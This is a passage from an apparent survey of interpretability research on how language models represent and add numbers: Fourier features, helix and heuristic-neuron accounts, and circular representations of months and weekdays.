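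## Periodic number embeddings in language models and what a Fourier spike shows

The networks discussed so far each learned one exactly defined operation. Language models also have periodic patterns in their number embeddings, even though they aren't explicitly trained to add modulo a fixed number. They learn from text, where numbers appear as dates, prices and page references.

Language models read text in chunks called tokens and have one embedding for each. Llama 3, for example, has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. Listing one coordinate of these embeddings in numerical order gives 1,000 values that one can Fourier transform. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2-XL in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* and found that waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. A wave with period 10 has the same value at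 3, 13 and 23.

Fu and colleagues, a team that includes all four people who wrote that paper, later found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models of other designs, and in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector. Plain counts of number tokens also have these spikes, which suggests a simple reason for the pattern. People presumably favour round numbers, so the counts rise at multiples of 5 and 10. If one coordinate of an embedding merely recorded how common each number is, its spectrum would have the same spikes.

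Fu and colleagues call this shared pattern spectral convergence. They contrast it with geometric convergence, where a linear probe can recover n mod T from the embedding of n. The probe scores each possible remainder with a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant, then picks the remainder with the highest score.

### What the power at a period measures

Numbers fall into T classes according to their remainder when divided by T, and each class has an average embedding. Between-class scatter is the mean squared distance of these averages from the overall average. Within-class scatter is the mean squared distance of the embeddings from their own class average. A linear probe works best when between-class scatter is large and within-class scatter is small.

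Averaging a class keeps only the waves that repeat every T numbers. Any other wave in the transform passes through the members of a class at evenly spaced points of its cycle, so its values cancel. For N numbers, with N divisible by T, it follows that

between-class scatter = (power at period T) / N

where the power includes the faster waves that fit a whole number of times into T, such as those with periods 5 and 2 when T is 10. If the power is zero, all the class averages coincide and no linear probe can fully separate the classes. (The theorem of Fu and colleagues goes further and says that no probe can beat guessing, which is slightly too strong. If 0, 2 and 4 have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and 1, 3 and 5 have 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero, but a cut at zero classifies four of the six correctly.)

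To show that power at a period is not sufficient, they construct an embedding that is a single number:

e(n) = Ar + Bm

Here r is the remainder and m counts how many full blocks of T lie below n. With N = 100 and T = 10, r is the last digit and m the tens digit. Set A = 1 and vary B:

| | B = 0.01 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of 3, 13 and 93 | 3.00, 3.01, 3.09 | 3, 13, 93 |
| Between-class scatter | 8.25 | 8.25 |
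| Within-class scatter | 0.0008 | 825 |
| Power at period 10 | 825 | 825 |
| Best accuracy of a linear probe | 100% | 19% |

Changing B moves all ten class averages by the same amount, so the between-class scatter and the power at period 10 stay the same. With B = 0.01, the ten classes form tight clusters, and nine cuts separate them. With B = 10, the embedding is the number itself, and the last digits repeat from 0 to 9 along this line. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten stretches, one per digit. At best, it labels 0 to 10 as "0", 11 to 21 as "1", and so on, which gets two numbers right in each of the first nine stretches and one in the last. With more numbers, the accuracy falls towards the 10% expected from guessing.

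The example proves a little less than it seems to, because with B = 10 the spectrum has plenty of power at period 10 but no spike there. The spectrum of a straight line falls smoothly from slow waves to fast ones. Replacing Bm with random noise makes a better example. With 1,000 numbers and noise that has a standard deviation of 10, the strongest period-10 component is about 26 times the noise at a typical frequency. That is an obvious spike, but a linear probe is right only about 14% of the time.

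The within-class scatter appears in the spectrum as power at all the other frequencies. But the spectrum sums over the coordinates, which discards direction. If Ar and Bm lay along separate axes, a probe could ignore the B axis and succeed however large B was. A linear probe can therefore succeed on one set of embeddings and fail on another with the same spectrum.

### Models with the same spikes

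To see whether this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which removes the share that guessing would get right:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Multiplied by 100, as here, it is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe. For period 2, a transformer scored 96 and Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, scored 95. The scores for period 10 also depended on the rule for updating the weights, either AdamW or a newer one called Muon:

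| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 (also recurrent) | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent design) | not reported | near 0 |

A kappa of 85.4 means the probe got about 87% of last digits right. Probes on the LSTM's embeddings stayed near chance for every remainder, although the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the number counts, so its embeddings may record little more than how common each number is.

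Fu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's poor results to its design rather than its size, because a version with 4 layers instead of 12 performed no better or worse. This is weak evidence, since testing a smaller network doesn't show what a larger one would learn. Better evidence is that adding residual connections, which let information skip a layer, raised the 12-layer LSTM's kappa from chance to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. The connections also reduced the ratio of within-class scatter in its widest direction to that in its narrowest from 8,569 to 1,048.

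The transformer's score for period 5 was only 63.5, lower than for period 10, although the last digit determines the remainder modulo 5. A linear probe may recognise each digit but be unable to group 3 with 8 if their embeddings are not next to each other. Scores for periods 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, were near chance.

### Which parts of the text matter

Fu and colleagues also kept the transformer and Muon fixed and removed different kinds of information from the training text. The spikes stayed nearly the same every time, but the probe scores did not:

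| Change | Kappa at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible at once | 77.2 |
| Only 64 tokens visible at once | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible at once | 53.0 |
| Only 8 tokens visible at once | 51.7 |
| At most 1 number visible at once | 45.0 |
| Only 2 tokens visible at once | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, common numbers more often | chance |

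The most informative row is the bottom one, where random replacement preserves how often each number occurs but destroys every link between a number and its surroundings. The spikes still appear, so how often numbers occur is enough to produce them. Separable remainders require more than that. When the model sees one number at a time, it can learn only from the surrounding words, and kappa still reaches 45.0. When the numbers come from other documents, they keep realistic sequences but lose their connection to the words, and kappa is 28.8. The surrounding words and the number sequences both help, but neither accounts for the full score.

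When Fu and colleagues trained the unmodified model further on sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, it learned faster than the model that had seen random numbers. This fits the idea that separable remainders are useful. But the model that had seen random numbers also couldn't learn anything else about numbers from text, including their size, so the comparison can't show that the remainders caused the difference.

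### Circles from word statistics

Training on text can also arrange embeddings in a circle without any arithmetic task. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove this for word vectors like those of word2vec, an older method that learns only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Each pair has a score, which is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance and negative if less often. To a good approximation, training makes the word vectors reproduce the strongest patterns in the table of these scores.

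Suppose the scores for the four seasons depend only on how far apart the seasons are:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

These patterns are the table's eigenvectors, lists of numbers that multiplication by the table only rescales. A cosine with one cycle per year has the values 1, 0, −1, 0, and the table turns it into 3, 0, −3, 0. The matching sine, 0, 1, 0, −1, also triples. The other two patterns, a constant and an alternation between 1 and −1, keep their size. The cosine and sine are therefore the strongest patterns. Using them as coordinates places the seasons on a circle, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1).

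This works for any cycle because each row of the table is the row above shifted by one place. The addition table from which *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derived its waves has the same symmetry, but here the symmetry comes from the text rather than the task.

For months, Karkada and colleagues found that the scores fall off roughly exponentially with the time between them. In their formula, a wave with n cycles per year then has energy proportional to

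2σ / (1 + π²σ²n²)

where σ, measured in half-years, says how slowly the scores fall off. With σ = 1, the yearly wave has 3.7 times the energy of the half-yearly one, so a plot of the two strongest directions shows a circle. Historical years do not wrap around, and the theory predicts an open curve for them. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia matched both predictions, apart from kinks in the curve at the two world wars, which many articles discuss. The language model Gemma 2 2B has similar shapes.

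Karkada and colleagues set all the co-occurrence scores between months to zero, and vectors with 1,000 coordinates still put the months in a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, so a month's position can be inferred from the words it occurs with. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

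A circle of months in a language model is therefore not evidence that the model calculates with months, since word2vec produces one without calculating anything. The theory explains less about the period of 10 in number embeddings. If co-occurrence depended smoothly on the distance between two numbers, the numbers would form an open curve like the years, dominated by waves with long periods. A strong wave of period 10 would require numbers with the same last digit to appear in similar contexts. Pairwise statistics also seem to be only part of the explanation, because word2vec scored 29.3 at period 10 when trained on the same text as the transformer, which scored 85.4.

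### Learning from addition alone

Models can also acquire separable remainders without natural text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on ordinary addition. The numbers had up to nine digits, split into tokens of three digits each. To add 123,456 and 789,700, the model has to get the last token of the answer from 456 + 700 = 1,156, write 156 and carry 1. Each token of the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, including any carry. The models used the same matrix for their input embeddings and output weights, so the need to produce these sums directly affected the embeddings. Probes recovered the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, all divisors of 1,000, almost perfectly, whether the models were trained with Muon or AdamW.

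When sums go up to 999, every number fits into one token and the model never has to take a remainder. In this setting, the spectra varied with the optimizer and the random initial weights, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, only one of two runs generalised. In a separate test on six-digit sums, three-digit tokens produced the spikes and the separable remainders, while six-digit tokens produced neither. How a model splits numbers into tokens can therefore determine whether it learns these features.

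The base also affects which remainders probes can separate. Training in base 15 made remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 separable, but in base 16 the probes failed. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of two numbers greater than 1 without a common factor, whereas 16 is not. But networks also learn waves for prime moduli, so this cannot be a general condition for learning them. With prime moduli, the key frequencies vary from run to run, and in base 16 the peaks were also at arbitrary frequencies. The base-16 model may therefore have usable waves that a probe for small remainders cannot detect.

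### How far the criticism reaches

Fu and colleagues call Fourier spikes "a weak diagnostic" and list the modulo-113 study and the GPT-2-XL paper among the works that inferred modular structure from such spikes. The LSTM and the number counts show that this criticism is correct when the spectrum is the only evidence.

Both papers, however, included evidence beyond the spectrum. Nanda and colleagues called the periodicity "suggestive evidence", then analysed the weights and ran ablations. Differences in how often numbers appeared in training could not have caused their spikes, because their network trained on a random sample of all pairs, in which every number is about equally common. Zhou and colleagues filtered the high-frequency components out of the attention and MLP outputs of a GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on addition, and its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 27.1%.

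The conclusion also holds for the usual periods in large pretrained models. Fu and colleagues probed eight of them, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and kappa was above 98 for periods 2, 5 and 10 in all eight. For period 7, DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4, while most of the others were at chance.

The criticism applies more strongly to claims of universality. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight models from three families and found the same 63 strongest frequencies in all of them. Randomly chosen tokens showed no such agreement, but they have no numerical order, so this control cannot rule out that the shared frequencies simply come from similar training text. The paper's probes, which were built from sine waves, are better evidence. They recovered the exact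 values of numbers left out of their training, using activations from natural sentences, and were right more than 90% of the time in most of the layers and models tested.

Like any probe result, geometric convergence does not show that the model uses the information. Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing use when they trained GPT-2-small from scratch on addition. The model reached 54% accuracy with random starting embeddings, and 100% in all five runs with fixed embeddings from a pretrained model. The pretrained embeddings clearly help, but they contain more than periodic components.

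In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found that their sine-based probe misread four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999) in a small Llama 3 model. When they adjusted the embeddings of these numbers until the probe read them correctly, the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This suggests that the model benefits from the sinusoidal pattern, but four numbers in one model are a small sample.

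Kadlčík and colleagues also found an exception, OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings barely resemble waves, and the sine-based probe reads them poorly. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, the second-lowest error rate of the eight models they tested. A model can evidently add well without clear waves in its input embeddings, though its later layers might still construct them.

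## Ordinary addition in open language models: trigonometry or many rules of thumb

A language model can have waves in its number embeddings and still add in some other way. Ordinary addition also differs from modular addition, because the answer to 36 + 59 must have the right size as well as the right last digit. Three studies looked inside models trained on text to see how they add. Two describe the calculation in terms of waves. The third describes it as a collection of rules of thumb, although it covers some of the same models.

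### Rough size and exact remainder

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, on sums of two numbers up to 260. They measured what each layer contributes by multiplying its output by the model's output weights, which gives a score for every possible answer. For "Put together 15 and 93", some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. The MLP in layer 33, for instance, raised the scores of even numbers.

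A preference for numbers near 108 is a slow wave across the candidate answers, and a preference for even numbers is a fast one. For 36 + 59, the slow waves favour numbers around 95 but hardly separate 95 from 94 or 96. A wave of period 2 favours odd numbers and a wave of period 5 favours multiples of 5, so together they pick out numbers ending in 5. The nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105, so the slow waves only have to locate the answer to within 5.

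Zhou and colleagues' filtering experiment also tested this division of labour by removing slow waves (periods above about 10) as well as fast ones, and by filtering attention and the MLPs separately. Without any filter, accuracy was 99.7%.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLPs evidently supply the size of the answer. Attention supplies more of the remainder, but the MLPs also contribute to it, since removing the fast waves from both does far more harm than removing them from attention alone. The errors are consistent with this: without slow waves in the MLPs, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit, and without fast waves in attention, they were off by less than 6.

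The fast waves come from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, starting from random weights, its layers showed no fast waves and it reached only 94.4% accuracy. Its wrong answers were often off by one, as expected of a model that estimates the size of the sum without computing the remainder.

Fine-tuning on sums might have created the mechanism, so the researchers also examined GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning, with four worked examples in the prompt. The layers of both models showed the same fast waves, and most of their errors were multiples of 10. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also multiples of 10, but outsiders cannot inspect those models' activations. The errors alone only hint at the same mechanism, because a model that adds digit by digit would also be off by 10 whenever it got the tens digit wrong by one.

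### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a complete procedure. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, without fine-tuning. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. In all three, they approximated the activations for a number a by

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

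The nine values in brackets are the number itself and its coordinates on four circles. The matrix C, which the researchers fitted to each model, turns these values into activations. With only one circle, the points would form an ordinary helix. Periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the spectrum of GPT-J's activations. The researchers chose the fourth period, 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10.

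Spikes alone are weak evidence, as Fu and colleagues showed, so the case for the helix rests on activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model first reads 36 + 59 and then 12 + 59. If one replaces the activations for 12 with those saved for 36, the logit for 95 should rise. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the rise from the real activations with the rise from various approximations to them. These are the results for GPT-J at the most favourable layer:

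| What they inserted | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| Real activations | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix preserved 86% of the effect with nine values. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the nine strongest directions did better than the helix, which suggests the model also stores numbers in other ways.

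In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. For 36 + 59, the circle of period 10 has 36 at 0.6 of a turn and 59 at 0.9. These add to 1.5 turns, which is the same position as 0.5, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle of period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 add to 0.95 of a turn, which represents 95.

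Suppose the model scores each candidate as the Clock algorithm does and all four circles count equally:

| Candidate | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 96 | 0.998 | 0.809 | 0.309 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 97 | 0.992 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1 | 1.49 |
| 105 | 0.809 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circles cannot separate 95 from 195, so the line has to do that. After 195, the numbers most easily confused with 95 are 85 and 105. This matches GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, which were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the imbalance to the logits' general tendency to favour smaller numbers.

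They also suggest why a model would use circles. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by their positions along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Small errors matter less on a circle of period 10, where neighbouring numbers are a tenth of a turn apart.

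Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 take in helices for a and b and produce one for a + b, but they do not show how the MLPs perform the addition. They suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities of the Clock algorithm, but could not find these identities in the weights. Their evidence does not fully support the name "Clock" for the procedure, because the Pizza algorithm would also produce waves in a + b.

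The account also fits Llama least well, although Llama is the best of the three models at addition. A helix for a + b reproduces less of the effect of the last-position activations in Llama than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two quantities computed from its input, may allow other algorithms. But the Clock itself requires multiplication, so gating alone does not explain the poorer fit.

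### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also analysed GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two sizes of Llama 3. They concentrated on Llama 3 8B, which correctly answers 97% of sums of numbers up to 300. The model still did arithmetic correctly when they kept only 200 neurons in each later layer, about 1.5% of the layer's total, and replaced the activations of the rest with averages.

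Many of these 3,200 neurons respond to a recognisable set of sums. One neuron in the last layer responds to sums in the 250s, and its output weights favour the answers 250 to 259. Another responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Nikankin and colleagues call each such neuron a heuristic and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". For 36 + 59, one neuron might respond because the sum ends in 5, another because it is between 90 and 100, and another because it is odd. Each slightly raises the logits of 95 and some other numbers, and the model answers 95 because the combined increase is largest for that number.

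To classify a neuron, they compared all the sums that satisfy a given rule, say k of them, with the k sums for which the neuron responded most strongly. (For rules about the answer, they also took the neuron's output weights into account.) If the two sets overlapped by more than 60%, they gave the neuron that rule's label. A neuron could have several labels, and 91% received at least one. The threshold is stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones. A random neuron would overlap by about 10% with the sums ending in 5, but by about 50% with the sums whose first number is even, since those make up half of all sums.

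Two kinds of ablation show that the labels are informative:

- **By rule.** Removing all the neurons with a given label lowered accuracy on sums that fit the rule by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Other sums suffered less.
- **By sum.** Removing the neurons whose labels fit a particular sum did far more damage than removing equally many whose labels did not. In Pythia, 25 neurons per layer were enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

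The labels therefore predict which neurons matter for which sum. But Nikankin and colleagues never replaced the neurons with their rules to see whether the model could still add, so the labels don't show that the rules account for Llama's 97%. The model's mistakes suggest that something is missing. On average, more labelled neurons fit the sums it got wrong than the sums it got right. The failures differed in that the neurons together gave slightly less support to the correct answer, and the labels don't specify how much support a neuron gives.

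### One neuron under two descriptions

A neuron that responds only to sums ending in 5 follows a rule of thumb, but its response is also a sum of five waves. As a function of the last digit, the response is 1 at 5 and 0 at the other nine digits. Its Fourier transform has waves of periods 10, 5, 3⅓ and 2½, each with 22% of the variance, and a wave of period 2 with the remaining 11%. The periods in the helix account for 56% of the variance.

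Suppose a neuron's activation follows a smooth wave of period 10, rising from zero for sums ending in 0 to a peak for sums ending in 5. The tenth of all sums that activate it most strongly are exactly those ending in 5, so it would pass the classification test with a perfect score.

The two studies also measure neurons at different points. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit waves to a neuron's input, before the nonlinear function, whereas Nikankin and colleagues look at its activation afterwards. If the input is a cosine of period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5, minus 0.85, it is positive only for those sums, because the cosine drops to 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6. With a ReLU, the neuron would then respond only to sums ending in 5. Smoother nonlinear functions have a similar effect.

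Other researchers have also been inconsistent in distinguishing algorithms from heuristics. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into evidence for one or the other. It puts Kantamneni and Tegmark in one group and Zhou and colleagues in the other, although both teams found waves of periods 2, 5 and 10. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the sum's last digit, its tens digit, and whether it is even. These neurons could fit either a trigonometric algorithm or a set of heuristics.

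The main disagreement is about whether the neurons form a system. In a wave algorithm, a neuron's phase determines its output weights, as in the doubling rule that Yip and colleagues found in a toy network. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron has its own rule, and knowing one neuron's rule doesn't help predict another's. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced neuron inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of its performance. But a bag of unrelated periodic rules could also pass that test, because their formula has 27 adjustable values per neuron. That makes about 124,000 values for the 4,587 neurons they fitted, compared with only 10,000 sums.

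Neither study tried a replacement with far fewer adjustable values, which would distinguish the two views. The Clock formula for the transformer that adds modulo 113 had five such values for all its logits. If one formula relating phases to output weights could replace all the important neurons without loss of accuracy, the model would have an algorithm in the same sense as the toy networks. "Bag of heuristics" would be the better description if each neuron needed its own rule to preserve accuracy.

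### Turning one digit

A weaker test is to edit a number's position on a circle and see whether the answer changes to match. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, did this with single digits. They first trained probes to read each digit from its own circle, with digit d at d/10 of a turn. The probes recovered all the digits of 91% of held-out numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In other bases, accuracy was usually no higher than 20%.

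These digit circles are hard to tell apart from the helix. The tens digit of 36 is at 0.30 of a turn on its own circle, while 36 is at 0.36 of a turn on the circle of period 100. A probe can recover the tens digit of every number from 0 to 99 by turning the number's position on the period-100 circle back by 0.045 of a turn and rounding to the nearest tenth.

A model that added 36 and 59 digit by digit would get 8 from the tens digits and have to carry 1 from the units to reach 9. On the circle of period 100, adding 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn gives 0.95, which already includes the carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether missed carries explained the GPT-J answers that were 10 too low. Problems whose units digits add up to more than 10 were no more common among those errors than elsewhere, which is evidence for the smooth circle, at least in GPT-J.

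Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved its representation of one digit to the opposite side of that digit's circle, which should add 5 to the digit modulo 10 and turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An edit that treats numbers as points on a line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore influence the answer but do not determine it alone.

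The helix account predicts some failures for the units digit. Adding 5 changes whether a number is odd or even, so rotating only the period-10 circle leaves it inconsistent with the period-2 circle. This conflict cannot explain all the failures, because it doesn't arise when adding 5 to the tens digit, yet that edit worked least often. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also represent the number in another form, or that some information moves on before the layer they edited.

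In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of MLP neurons for units, tens and hundreds. When they edited one group, the answer changed at that digit. This is evidence of organisation above the level of single rules, as is the finding in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that 28 neurons in Llama write waves of particular periods.

Researchers still dispute whether such organisation amounts to an algorithm. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Llama's addition circuit as general and reliable enough to justify trusting the model on unseen sums, as long as it keeps using that circuit. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examines whether a model can add numbers beyond the range it was trained on. In a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic, probes at the answer position could recover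 the last digits of both inputs but could barely recover the last digit of the sum. This is evidence that the model does not represent a + b as a helix.

Failure outside the training range would not by itself be evidence for rules of thumb, though, because a helix also has a limited range. GPT-J's number representations change abruptly at 100. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that the two mechanisms may also coexist, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods in the same model.

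### Symbols, code and words

Nikankin and colleagues tested sums written in symbols. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems, using three Llama models. For each format, they ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer, then selected those that ranked high in all three. When they replaced the activations of the other neurons in the later MLPs with averages, the models kept nearly full performance on addition.

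They then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the circuit's activations. The shared neurons do carry the result in every format, but they are in the layers that produce the answer, so copying their activations may insert the correct answer rather than repair the calculation.

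The rules were less stable across formats than the neurons. In Llama 3 8B, only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons had the same kinds of label in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Most labels overlapped, more than they would by chance. Still, if a neuron's label changes with the wording while its role in the answer stays the same, the label probably doesn't fully describe what the neuron does.

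In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) asked whether arithmetic has its own circuits. In five models, they found the 2.5% of connections that mattered most for each of ten tasks and tested whether the connections for one task could support another. The models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". Circuits for arithmetic gave little support to linguistic tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and vice versa.

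The circuit a model uses seems to depend more on the task than on the symbols, since models used different circuits to calculate an expression and to spell it out in words. However, in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for spelling out expressions also calculated them reasonably well, perhaps because every circuit was fixed at 2.5% of connections and so included some that the easier task doesn't need.

Kisako and colleagues also asked the models which part of an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. The circuits for this task and for calculating the answer could only partly replace each other. From this, they suggest that the models may not work through an expression step by step, and may instead handle several terms at once with memorised answers or heuristics. This is speculation, because their method identifies which connections matter but not what those connections compute.

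## Months and weekdays in Llama: circular representations the addition does not use

Questions about months and weekdays can be answered by modular addition. For example, six months after August is February because 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Language models represent months and weekdays as circles, but Llama does not use these circles for the addition, although it could in principle find the answer by moving around them, much as toy networks do.

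In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles with sparse autoencoders, which express a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. They grouped similar directions and plotted the activations each group accounts for. In GPT-2, weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months.

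They then asked models to complete sentences like "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125, respectively. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would get, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral and Llama use the circles by editing the activations at the name of the day or month. They moved the point on the circle to a different day or month and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in all the activations from a question about that day or month. They concluded that the models use these exact circles for modular arithmetic.

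The experiment shows that later layers read the day from the circle, but not how they add. A model that rotates the point for Monday by two days would respond to the edit the same way as one that turns Monday into a number and adds 2.

### Between two weekdays

Engels and colleagues also noticed that the phrase "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral's representation of Monday towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar but small shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did.

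These shifts also barely changed the times of day that Llama predicted. When Gupta and colleagues moved the representation of Wednesday halfway to Thursday, the hour Llama predicted after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues had reported in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) that moving activations along a curve through the seven days changes a model's output smoothly. Gupta and colleagues saw this only when they moved the activations in layer 28, close to the output. In layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The circle therefore behaves more like seven separate states, at least for weekdays. A model could still add by rotating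 from one state to another in whole-day steps, so this result doesn't settle how it adds.

### What rotation predicts

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues directly tested whether Llama 3.1 8B adds months by moving around a circle. On a circle of twelve months, August is at 8/12 of a turn. Adding six months, or 6/12, gives 14/12, which is the same position as 2/12, February. If Llama worked this way, the number 14 would never appear inside the model, and sums that go past December would be no harder than sums that don't.

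With offsets of up to one full cycle, Llama answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly. (An hour question asks, for example, what time it will be four hours after 18:00.) Most of the errors were on questions that go past the end of the cycle. The pattern is clearer when offsets go up to two cycles and the questions are sorted by the sum, counting January and Monday as 1:

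| Sum | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Between one and two cycles | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| Between two and three cycles | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

This is evidence against rotation, but it isn't conclusive, because larger sums also tend to involve larger offsets, and people rarely write "twenty months after October". A better test is to look for a representation of the number 14 inside the model.

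### Swapping one quantity at a time

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test whether part of a network holds a particular quantity. It can be used to find where Llama holds the starting month.

1. Write the hypothesis as a small program that takes a starting month and an offset and returns the answer.
2. Run Llama on "six months after October" and save its activations.
3. Run it on "two months after April", but replace the part that supposedly holds the starting month with the saved version.
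4. Make the same replacement in the program. It now has October and an offset of two, so it returns December. Check whether Llama does too.

The share of question pairs on which the two agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The difficulty is knowing which part to replace, since a quantity can be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns the directions in which the quantity lies. For a single direction r of length 1, the edited activations are

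h + (r · h′ − r · h) r

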